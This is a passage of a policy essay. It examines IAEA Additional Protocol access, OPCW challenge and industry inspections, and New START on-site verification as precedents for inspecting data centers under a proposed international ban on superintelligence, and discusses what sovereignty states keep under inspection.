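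Complementary access is a small part of this work, probably fewer than 200 visits a year worldwide, or little more than one for each of some 140 states with a Protocol. The agency has roughly 300 inspectors, and safeguards cost its regular budget around €150 million a year. That would buy about 4,000 AI chips at Alexander's figure of $40,000 each, far fewer than a leading AI data center contains. The IAEA's *Programme and Budget 2026–2027* keeps spending flat in nominal terms, so inflation will reduce its real value while demand for the agency's services grows.

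The system's coverage has gaps. At the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons, or 73%, had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt have not joined the Protocol. Some states with little nuclear material have an old exemption that suspends most of the agency's checks. At the end of 2025, 11 states still had this exemption, and the agency no longer draws any conclusion about them.

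Even with a Protocol, the IAEA often cannot say that a state's declaration is complete. Of the 138 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in 2025, it concluded that 75 still had all their nuclear material in peaceful use. For the other 63, Sada El-Balad reports, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether anything undeclared existed. These unfinished evaluations do not mean that the agency suspected cheating, since checking a whole country for undeclared activity can take years and some of these states had little nuclear industry to check.

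### What the system found and missed

The Protocol has brought some undeclared nuclear work to light. South Korea's Protocol entered into force in 2004, and within months the government disclosed that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium in 2000. The quantity had no military value, but Seoul had kept the work from the agency until it had to prepare its wider declaration. In Iran, which was applying the Protocol provisionally, inspectors used complementary access from 2019 and found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places, as the IAEA Director General told the Board. The places looked ordinary, and visits to declared plants would not have revealed the work.

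The best-known inspection failures after 1991 happened in states with no Protocol in force. Libya bought centrifuge technology on the black market and gave up its program in 2003 under pressure from American and British intelligence. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria that the agency later judged was very likely a reactor under construction. Neither case proves that the Protocol would have caught the cheating, since both states could have left their projects undeclared and obstructed visits.

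No secret weapons program is publicly known to have survived in a state with a Protocol in full force. This is encouraging, but governments with something to hide can stay out or leave, and Iran stopped applying the Protocol in 2021. It is therefore unclear how much of the good record is due to inspectors and how much to the willingness of honest states to sign.

The Protocol's text supports the first premise, that the inspection regimes were intrusive, more strongly than its use does. A foreign official can demand entry to any building on a nuclear site with two hours' notice, and can ask to take samples at a place the government has never declared. Few governments would accept this in other industries. But a typical state receives perhaps one such visit a year, during office hours, and the inspectors are escorted and may not tell other governments what they learned. Inspections under a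 ban on superintelligence may need to be stricter, because such a ban could tolerate far fewer missed violations.

Under the Protocol, inspectors may examine dust, equipment and some records, but they have no right to question employees. In 2005, after two and a half years of investigating Iran, the agency needed more than physical evidence, so it asked for access to individuals, including scientists, and to documents about purchases. It acknowledged that these requests went beyond what the safeguards agreement and the Protocol formally required.

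## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans the making, keeping and use of chemical weapons. It binds the great powers on the same terms as other members. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 193 member states in December 2025. Only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members. Unlike IAEA inspectors, inspectors under the Convention have the right to question employees, though government officials sit in and may object to questions they consider irrelevant.

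The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, can carry out two kinds of inspection. Routine inspections cover sites that a government has declared, such as weapons depots, former weapons factories and civilian chemical plants. A challenge inspection starts when one member accuses another of breaking the convention and names a place in its territory, which could be a barracks or a private garage. The OPCW then sends a team to search it. On paper, this comes close to the power that troubles Thiel, which is the power to look anywhere.

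### No right of refusal

Article IX requires a member to allow inspection of "any facility or location" under its control, according to *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The host has no right to refuse under the treaty, although US law authorizes the president to do so.

The accuser sends its request simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a committee of 41 member governments. The accuser must describe its suspicion and supply the supporting information, but it may withhold the exact location until the Director-General has to notify the host. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour, checks that it is complete and assembles a team, which cannot include nationals of either country.

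The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention, and only by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 votes. An abstention therefore helps the requesting state. Neither that state nor the state to be inspected may vote. The inspection team prepares to leave while the Council deliberates.

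The host learns of the inspection at least 12 hours before the team reaches the point of entry, usually an airport. The later deadlines, set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Part X Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, run from the team's arrival there. For a place that the host has never declared, they are:

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened by then |
|---|---|
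| 12 | The host has begun recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 | The host has accepted the boundary the accuser drew, or proposed another |
| 36 | The host has brought the team to the boundary |
| 108 | The host has let the team inside |
| 192 | The team has finished its 84 hours of inspection, unless the host agreed to an extension |

The last figure assumes the host used all its time, and it leaves out briefings. The host has much less time at most declared plants, where it must bring the team to the boundary within 24 hours and let it in no more than three hours later.

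The host may propose a larger boundary than the accuser's, but not a smaller one. A larger boundary keeps the inspectors' instruments farther from the buildings. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team reaches the site, the host's boundary applies, but the host must still let inspectors into the area the accuser named.

Meanwhile the inspectors secure the site, mostly by watching the exits. They log, photograph and film departing traffic, and they may take air, soil and wastewater samples in a strip up to 50 meters wide outside the boundary. They may also inspect departing vehicles, within limits negotiated with the host. They are not allowed to search departing people or their private cars, so a technician could leave with a notebook or a vial.

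A host can have five days, including the 12 hours of notice, between learning of the accusation and giving inspectors access. That is much longer than the Additional Protocol's 24 hours. The delay matters less for chemical weapons than it might seem, because they are bulky and leave traces. British chemists found breakdown products of the nerve agent sarin in soil from a Kurdish village in Iraq four years after an attack.

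Once inside, inspectors work under managed access. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose only some of the buildings to inspect, and it may limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to a room. It must allow "the greatest degree of access" that its constitutional rules on property and searches permit, which in some countries means officials need a warrant. It must also make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is unrelated to the accusation.

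A ban on superintelligence could not simply copy these rules. Operators could stop a computation and erase its results well within five days, and a host allowed to log off its computers could hide what data center inspectors would need to check.

The accuser may propose an observer, who can advise the inspectors and telephone the accuser's embassy. The host may refuse the observer, but the final report must record the refusal. The inspectors submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning and a final one within 30 days of finishing the inspection. Every member state receives the final report, which also rates how well the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether the host broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the costs.

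### Twenty-nine years without a request

No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection. The OPCW confirmed this in its *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) and again in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (October 2025), a paper for a UN conference. No request had become public by December 2026.

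Inspectors still practice, and in May 2025, 13 of them worked through mock cases in Slovakia using real chemical agents. But many governments have not made the arrangements that a real case would need. According to OPCW figures, by the end of that month 51 members had not named the places where inspectors may enter the country, and 107 had provided no information on which radio frequencies a team could use. Only 144 had waived visas or had issued or promised the two-year visas that the Convention requires. These gaps might let a government delay a team without refusing anything.

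Governments seldom explain why they did not do something, so any account of this record is partly guesswork. The explanation most favorable to the Convention is deterrence. Gade (2013), a former OPCW chief inspector, called the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the Convention, and the prospect of one may well have discouraged some governments from cheating. But nobody can distinguish a government that was deterred from one that never wanted chemical weapons. Syria was not deterred, and neither was Russia if Britain and its allies are right.

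Retaliation is a plausible worry for countries with many secret bases. Cuba has accused the United States of violating the Convention at Guantánamo Bay, and the United States has accused Iran of violations, but neither country requested an inspection. A government that demands to search a rival's base can expect a demand in return, and the Council could block a retaliatory request only if 31 members voted to do so within 12 hours. Fear of retaliation doesn't explain why countries with few military secrets haven't requested inspections either.

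A failed search would do any accuser some harm. In 1993, before the Convention took effect, American officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and Beijing demanded an apology. Under the Convention, the accuser must also reveal some of its intelligence at the outset, and the host can have up to five days to prepare, during which evidence could disappear. If it does, a guilty government can show every other member a report that inspectors found nothing.

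No government can veto a challenge inspection, so the protection great powers have is political. Britain blames Russian operatives for the 2018 attack with the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, but it asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was, not to search a Russian laboratory. In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from a frog toxin, epibatidine, and sent the OPCW a joint statement. That November, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the Convention and said the OPCW's necessary next step was to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine. Britain would have learned little about a battlefield from a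 challenge inspection, and Russia could probably have cleaned a small laboratory in time or broken the treaty by turning the team away.

A victim also has the easier option of inviting the OPCW to examine samples on its own territory, which involves no formal accusation and no entry into a hostile country. The OPCW has run special missions of various kinds in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain. It has made three such visits to Ukraine, where samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare.

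The design of the procedure makes all these inhibitions worse. The IAEA's own staff decide where to send inspectors, so a visit under the Additional Protocol need not set one government against another. The OPCW's staff cannot start an investigation, as the Director-General reminded members in OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). A member state has to accuse another by name. In Sudan's civil war, reports of chemical attacks have not led to an inspection because, by March 2026, no state had made a sufficiently substantiated request. Fear of a failed search and the availability of easier options probably explain most of the non-use, as does the expectation of open defiance for the strongest countries.

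### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the Convention in October 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The Executive Council went beyond the ordinary rules and authorized inspections of any site that a member linked to the Syrian weapons program, unless the Director-General found the request unwarranted. The UN Security Council also ordered Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site. Other governments therefore had little need for Article IX in Syria. This makes the case less useful for explaining why they never used the article than for judging how much a right of access achieves when the host is lying.

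Inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of more than 1,300 tons of declared chemicals. In January 2016 the OPCW confirmed that everything Syria had declared had been destroyed, but it could never confirm that the declaration was complete. It used a series of special teams rather than a challenge inspection. One team questioned Syrian officials about gaps in the declaration and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues. A Fact-Finding Mission investigated reported attacks, but International Peace Institute (2017) notes that its mandate did not include assigning blame, whereas an investigation under Article IX would have covered whether a member state was responsible.

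In 2018, OPCW members created a team that could name those responsible for chemical attacks. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021), published on the website al-bab, recounts that in April 2020 the OPCW blamed Bashar al-Assad's government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017. Syria had either hidden sarin or made more. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, but SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, points out that Syria still had to declare its weapons and accept inspections.

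Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. More than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons program, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). That is far too many to search in one 84-hour visit. In the first year inspectors reached 20 of them, and Syria handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. By March 2026, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported that in May inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

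Evidence disappeared in Syria even though the government was cooperating with inspectors. In August 2025, former officials told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authorities to leave them in place but postponed its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on January 27, 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and Syria opened an investigation.

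In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights and, as AP (2026) reported, approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stockpile at a site north of Damascus. The fall of the government did more to expose the hidden weapons than any right of access had in the preceding decade.

### What an unused power can prove

Challenge inspections are a weaker precedent than the treaty's wording suggests. Almost every government has given up its right to refuse one, so a similar clause in an AI treaty is conceivable. But no challenge inspection has ever taken place, so nobody knows how one would affect a country or the people in it. Defenders of a ban on superintelligence therefore cannot use them as evidence that intrusive inspection leaves liberty intact.

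Governments have had the right to demand a search anywhere in a member state for 29 years, and none has used it. This record gives little support to critics who expect international bodies to make fuller use of their powers over time. It is more worrying for anyone who wants the ban to work, because a treaty that relies on one government to accuse another may never produce an inspection.

The routine visits are better evidence. The OPCW had conducted 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by August 2025, and at its recent pace the total must have passed 5,000 in 2026. Many of these visits were to private factories, whose owners had trade secrets to protect and had done nothing to arouse suspicion.

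The Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and also covers plants that could be adapted to make weapons. The OPCW inspected 200 sites in 39 countries in 2025:

| What the plant handles | Example | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 chemicals, with little peaceful use | Sarin, in small amounts for research on protection | 24 hours | Varies by facility | 11 |
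| Schedule 2 chemicals, with some peaceful use | Thiodiglycol, for inks and for mustard gas | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, for plastics and once a battlefield gas | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Solvents and similar products | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

The last group, made up of ordinary businesses, resembles data centers more closely than anything the IAEA inspects. A visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours on the plant, its safety rules and its confidential areas. According to guidance from India's National Authority CWC, inspectors may then ask questions and examine records, and have unimpeded access to the plant site within the limits of their mandate. India had received 383 inspections by June 2024 (National Authority CWC, 2024), including about 25 in most years between 2011 and 2019.

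Inspection powers are subject to legal and political checks. The inspectors have diplomatic immunity, but they must obey local law and, as far as their task allows, stay out of the country's internal affairs. National governments deal with the companies. In Britain, an act of Parliament grants the powers to do this, and the responsible minister must report to Parliament on them every year, as in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*.

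The inspections also place few demands on plants. Members have declared roughly 4,000 plants in the last group, so at 130 inspections a year the average plant would be inspected about once every 30 years. It would get five days' notice, and the visit would last no more than a day. Inspectors check what the reactors produce and have little reason to ask who buys it. They also visit only declared plants, so routine inspections would be unlikely to expose a program as well hidden as Syria's. The record shows that foreign officials can check private industry on a modest scale without much trouble, but a ban on superintelligence would require more than that.

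In 2026 the OPCW could not be sure it could pay for even this modest schedule. It had planned 210 industry inspections for the year and 241 for 2027. By November it was missing about a quarter of its annual €83 million budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). A weapons expert quoted in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026) said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million share by October. The Director-General asked every division to pause operational activities from December 1, including deployments to Syria, where inspectors were still preparing to destroy Assad's weapons.

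## On-site verification under New START

Under New START, American and Russian officials inspected each other's nuclear forces, with no international inspectorate. The two governments took disputes to a joint commission that could make decisions only if both agreed. The treaty covered strategic weapons, which have the range to reach one country from the other: land-based intercontinental missiles, missiles on submarines, and heavy bombers. It took effect on February 5, 2011, and expired on February 5, 2026, but inspections had stopped in 2020.

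### The limits and the data behind them

Each side could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on at most 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. A third limit, of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers, restricted how many empty silos either side could keep ready for a sudden buildup. Both sides had seven years to comply. In March 2012, the United States had 1,737 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,492, according to State Department figures, so only the United States still had to cut warheads to meet the limit.

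The warhead total was partly a convention, because each deployed bomber counted as one warhead although it could carry many more. Neither air force normally kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. The treaty did not limit stored warheads or shorter-range nuclear weapons, and inspectors had no right to count them.

The two governments exchanged figures twice a year on everything the treaty limited. Between exchanges, they notified each other of events such as a missile's move to a depot, through offices called Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The Arms Control Association reported in 2011 that they also had to give notice when a heavy bomber spent more than 24 hours outside its home country. Each side gave the other recordings of flight data from a few missile tests a year.

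Every missile and bomber carried a permanent code, called a unique identifier, which the owner applied with its own technology and reported to the other side. Inspectors could read the code and compare it with the database. If inspectors found a missile at a depot when the database listed its code at a distant base, the owner would have to explain why it had sent no notification of the move. The codes therefore made it harder to hide extra missiles among the declared ones.

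The treaty also relied on each side's national technical means, such as satellites. Each side could count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. A large missile can carry ten or more, so inspectors had to check the number on site.

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year at the sites on the agreed list. Ten could be at bases with deployed weapons, and eight at places that held only non-deployed weapons, such as depots and test ranges.

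The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed New START, thought the treaty provided too little on-site verification. Its paper *New START* listed twelve types of inspection and exhibition under the earlier START I, and argued that only two of that treaty's main verification provisions had survived relatively intact. New START also dropped the permanent monitoring of missile factories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) suggests that expense and greater trust between the two countries may explain the change.

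New START was stricter than START I in one respect. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and inspectors checked only that a missile did not carry more. Under New START, inspectors checked the actual number on a particular missile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

### Counting warheads under covers

Before inspecting a Russian missile base, the United States gave Russia at least 32 hours' notice of the inspectors' flight but did not say which base they would inspect. After the plane landed, Russian officials examined the team's equipment and could impound anything that might serve a purpose other than inspection. The American team leader then named the base, normally within four hours of arrival.

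From that point the Russian side had one hour to freeze movement at the base, which would not have been enough time to change the number of warheads on many missiles. Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, crews could not remove missiles, open closed silo doors or start taking warheads off. Closed vehicles large enough to hold a missile could not leave. The hosts then had up to a day to bring the team to the base.

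At the base, the escorts told the American inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then picked a missile to check. The hosts therefore had to declare a figure for every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would choose.

A small number of visits can deter cheating under this rule. Suppose a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles. Checking one missile at random would have a 10% chance of finding the extra warheads, and *n* checks would have a chance of 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or about 65% for ten checks and 96% for thirty. Thirty missile checks would have taken more than three years, because some of the ten yearly visits went to bomber bases. But a government planning to cheat for a decade could hardly expect to avoid detection.

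The inspectors next used a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they were at the right silo. The inspectors could have used a receiver of their own to spy, and the hosts could have rigged one they supplied. The hosts therefore supplied two receivers, and the inspectors tested them near the airport at two known locations, one chosen by each side. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a container until they reached the silo. A reading within 12 seconds of arc of the declared position, or about 370 meters from north to south, was close enough.

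The inspectors could watch the silo door open, usually from no more than 50 meters away. If the crew took the front section of the missile elsewhere for viewing, the inspectors could follow the vehicle and keep it in sight. They could check that the viewing room held no other warheads, and then watch or seal its exits. The crew then prepared the front section out of the inspectors' sight.

During this preparation, the crew could put a cover over each warhead. Some covers were rigid cones, which the inspectors could measure beforehand. Others were soft, or combined a frame with a soft outer layer. The covers could hide the warheads' exact shape and surface, but the number of warheads had to remain unmistakable. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look from within five meters. Afterward the team could search the room, including the space under the nose cone, for any warhead the crew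 had removed and hidden.

The missile might also carry non-warhead objects, such as decoys meant to confuse missile defenses. The escorts had to show that these were non-nuclear, and they could choose to do so with a neutron detector. Plutonium gives off neutrons, so a warhead raises the count. The escorts averaged two readings of the natural background taken at least 50 meters from the missile. An object passed if its own average reading was no higher than *b* + 4√*b*, rounded up, where *b* is the background average.

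For example, with a background of 100 counts, an object passed at 140 or below. Random counts fluctuate by roughly the square root of their size, so with this margin a harmless object would fail only about once in 30,000 tests. The detector counted neutrons but did not measure their energy, which would have revealed more about the source. The crew could also move the real warheads away or shield them so that they did not affect the reading.

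The inspectors never tested whether the objects under the covers were real warheads. They did not need to, because the treaty set a maximum, and a dummy counted as a warhead would only have used up part of its owner's allowance. Neither side had to solve the hardest problem in warhead inspection, which is proving that a weapon is genuine without revealing how it works. Negotiators can protect secrets more easily if they choose a rule that inspectors can check from the outside.

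Similar precautions applied to everything else the inspectors did. They wore civilian clothes and could not use personal electronic devices at the site. If a question arose about an object or building, the escort photographed it with the host's camera from an angle both sides had agreed on. The inspectors brought mostly measuring tapes, flashlights, seals and calculators. Even so, they must have learned something from the routines and the condition of the equipment during their hours inside a rival's nuclear base.

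### Two equal quotas

Both governments used all 18 of their inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. By early 2023, the United States had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications. At the maximum rate, the two sides together would have conducted 324 inspections in nine full years, so both must have used almost their entire quota every year until the pandemic.

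The quota probably explains most of the contrast with the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which have never been used. Under New START, the United States and Russia each had an ordinary right to inspect the other's bases. Each government also knew that its own bases would be inspected in turn, which gave it a reason to treat inspectors decently and keep its demands moderate. If it had asked to see the other side's warheads uncovered, for example, it would have had to uncover its own.

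Verification of the INF Treaty, START I and New START appears to have worked well. Baker found no known major failure, though undetected cheating would not appear in that record. Neither government had much reason to cheat, however, while it could still deploy enough weapons to destroy the other. Baker also notes that Washington and Moscow agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear bases, which he takes as a sign that governments might accept doing the same for data centers. But satellites could find most missile bases anyway, so the disclosure revealed less than it may seem.

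### Suspension and expiry

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the only extension it allowed. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States tried to restart inspections. That August, Russia announced that it was temporarily exempting its sites from inspection. It said that Western restrictions on Russian flights and visas kept its inspectors out of the United States, while Americans could still travel to Russia. The United States denied this.

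Russia also postponed a meeting of the joint commission in November 2022, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2024). In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of the treaty for the first time, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). Vladimir Putin announced in February that Russia was suspending its participation. He complained that the West wanted to inspect air bases that Ukraine had attacked with drones, and said the West had helped with the attacks.

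The treaty allowed a party to withdraw after three months' notice, but it had no procedure for suspension. The State Department called Russia's suspension "irresponsible and unlawful", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The only practical US response was to withhold what Russia was withholding. Russia had stopped sending notifications, and The Washington Times (2023) reported that the United States stopped sending its own on June 1. The United States also revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

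Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but neither could any longer properly check the other's claim. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. A few more would have been a violation, and satellites could not have detected them.

Before the treaty expired, Putin offered to keep its limits for another year if Washington did the same. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast recorded the week the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. They reached no treaty in that time. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington had turned down Putin's offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China. A source told the paper that the two sides were not talking and that Moscow saw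 no point in making new proposals.

China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. An equal limit would therefore either hold China to a much smaller arsenal than it might want or let it build several thousand more warheads. Inspections would also be riskier for China, since a country with fewer weapons depends more on its rivals not knowing exactly where they are. The Kremlin's spokesman said in October that Moscow wants any future talks to take account of British and French weapons too (VietNamNet, 2026).

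Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and pledged dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). By then nothing had replaced New START's limits or inspections, and the United States and Russia were each relying on their own intelligence.

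### Sovereign rivals and absent citizens

New START is strong evidence that a state can admit a rival's officials to its most sensitive military sites and remain sovereign. Neither the United States nor Russia gave an outside body authority over itself. Russia ended the inspections when it chose to, and no one could make it resume them. The inspections were therefore unlike the regime Thiel fears, which nobody could leave.

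That freedom to leave is a problem for advocates of a ban on superintelligence. The inspections ended largely because of the war in Ukraine, not a dispute over missiles. The United States and Russia could tolerate this because each had enough weapons to retaliate even if the other secretly added a few hundred. An interruption of several years would be far more dangerous under a ban that had to catch every violator. A treaty that prevented such interruptions would have to be harder to leave, which would make it harder to reconcile with sovereignty than New START was.

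The equality behind New START would also be hard to reproduce in a worldwide AI treaty, because most members would have no leading AI companies and few large data centers. They would agree to inspections at home with little prospect of inspecting anything comparable abroad.

New START offers very little evidence about how inspections affect civil liberties. The inspected property belonged to the armed forces, and the people on site were mostly soldiers, officials and contractors who had already accepted strict security rules. Inspectors had no reason to ask about anyone's opinions, customers or private messages, and the records they took home concerned missiles and bombers. Most large AI data centers, by contrast, belong to companies and process the data of millions of people.

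## How states kept their sovereignty under inspection

Russia stopped American inspections of its missile bases by refusing them, which is a clear sign of sovereignty. But the second premise of the argument from precedent covers many other states. Under that premise, they kept both their legal independence and authority over their own territory. A state can be legally independent without having much authority over its territory. Poland and Hungary, for example, signed treaties in their own names throughout the Cold War, while the Soviet Union largely determined what kind of government they had.

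### Four meanings of one word

Stephen Krasner, an American political scientist, argued in a 1999 book that states have never been as sovereign as people suppose. According to Krasner, in *Sovereignty*, leaders have usually respected one another's legal independence but have been much readier to override the principle that outsiders should keep out of a country's affairs. He distinguished four kinds of sovereignty, which Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, defined again:

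- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states as an independent country that can make agreements.
- Vattelian sovereignty, named after an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, is the absence of any outside authority within the country.
- Domestic sovereignty is the government's own authority at home and its ability to make people obey.
- Interdependence sovereignty is the ability to control what crosses the border.

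No country lost its capacity to make treaties by admitting inspectors from the IAEA or the OPCW. By contrast, the United Nations' *Law of Treaties* (1952) observed that a protected state usually could not make treaties, because its protector made them on its behalf. States' domestic sovereignty probably grew a little under inspection, since governments had to pass laws that let them bring inspectors into private plants. Their control of their borders shrank slightly, because a government must issue visas to inspectors it has accepted.

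Inspectors affect Vattelian sovereignty more than any other kind. They have a right to enter, and sometimes the host may not refuse, but they cannot give orders to anyone who lives there. The IAEA has a few hundred inspectors, who collect dust samples. Krasner's examples of lost autonomy go much further. In 1881 the Ottoman Empire, close to default, let its foreign creditors collect some of its taxes, and by 1912 their administration had more than 8,000 employees.

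Krasner also distinguished the ways states come to accept outside interference. In what he calls a contract, each ruler gives up some autonomy on condition that the others keep their side of the bargain, and all expect to gain. New START fits this description well. Krasner pointed out that states can voluntarily compromise their Vattelian sovereignty by using their legal sovereignty to sign a treaty. Coercion and imposition leave the weaker state worse off, as when the Security Council forced inspections on Iraq in 1991.

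### A steamship in the Kiel Canal

The leading legal authority on this point is the case of the *Wimbledon*, an English steamship that a French company had chartered. In March 1921 the ship arrived at Germany's Kiel Canal with 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores for Poland. German officials turned it away because Germany was neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. But the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with it. Germany argued that a neutral's rights were an essential part of its sovereignty and that it could not have signed them away in advance.

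In the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923), the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this defense. The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but denied that the state gives up its sovereignty by signing one, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". By the same reasoning, a government that agrees to admit inspectors is exercising its sovereignty.

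Germany was an awkward example of this principle, since it had signed the Treaty of Versailles after losing a war. The German judge, Walther Schücking, dissented because he thought that a special right over foreign territory should limit the owner's sovereignty as little as possible (Schücking 1923). The majority partly agreed, accepting that a doubtful clause should be read narrowly, but not so narrowly that the reading contradicted the clause's plain words.

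The judgment makes legal sovereignty so hard to lose that keeping it shows little about anything else. Its examples of lasting restrictions included the Panama Canal, where Panama had granted the United States the use, occupation and control of a strip of land in perpetuity. Panama remained a sovereign state throughout, although an American governor ran a zone across the middle of it. If that arrangement is compatible with sovereignty, so is almost any inspection, and the judgment will not reassure a critic who worries about control.

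Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American lawyers who had served in government, took the idea further in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that most states can no longer achieve much alone, so sovereignty now consists largely in being a member in good standing of the agreements that govern international life. This helps explain why so many governments accept inspectors, since a country that stays outside may lose trade, technology and influence. But their account of sovereignty fits some countries badly. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, lost nearly all its good standing, and kept a firmer grip on its own territory than most members have on theirs.

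### What inspectors do take away

Opponents of such treaties suspect that lawyers have defined sovereignty so that the treaties do not appear to reduce it. Brookings' *The Sovereignty Wars* (2017) traces this suspicion to a debate in Boston in March 1919, when Senator Henry Cabot Lodge attacked the plan for a League of Nations. Lodge complained that other countries would gain a say over American immigration and tariffs, and that the draft gave members no way to withdraw. He did not want the United States to have to submit to a vote of other nations "with no recourse except to break a treaty". Conservatives such as John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, have made similar arguments since.

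Brookings' book divides sovereignty into authority, autonomy and influence. It defends international agreements but concedes that they take away some autonomy. The United States had to accept certain standards and abide by decisions of the agency's Board when it joined the IAEA, and it gave up a whole class of weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In return, the book argues, the country reaffirmed its authority to make such commitments and gained influence over the spread of weapons, which it could not have stopped alone. The book also notes that the United States can always leave, though leaving has drawbacks. This argument is persuasive for the United States, but a small country that depends on foreign loans or fuel has much less freedom to use the same legal right to leave.

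In practice, a government that accepts inspectors no longer decides alone who may enter a laboratory or when. It also lets outsiders judge whether it has kept its word, and their verdict can cost it money. A state that withdraws can bar inspectors again, but it cannot take back what they have already learned. For a government with valuable secrets, this may be the most serious loss.

The critics are therefore right that states give something up, whatever the law calls it. Governments gave up little in the three regimes, mainly because they had built in several limits.

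### How governments kept control

The first protection was consent, since no general rule of international law obliges a state to accept arms inspectors, and governments have often declined. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections. The United States rejected a proposal to add checks because, as Wasil and colleagues report, it was concerned about proprietary information.

States that consented to inspection also kept a share in running the inspectorate. Of the 35 seats on the IAEA's Board, 13 are guaranteed to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22. The Board chooses the Director General, subject to the Conference's approval. The agency can only report violations to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto sanctions. A permanent member therefore risks little more than embarrassment from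 an adverse report.

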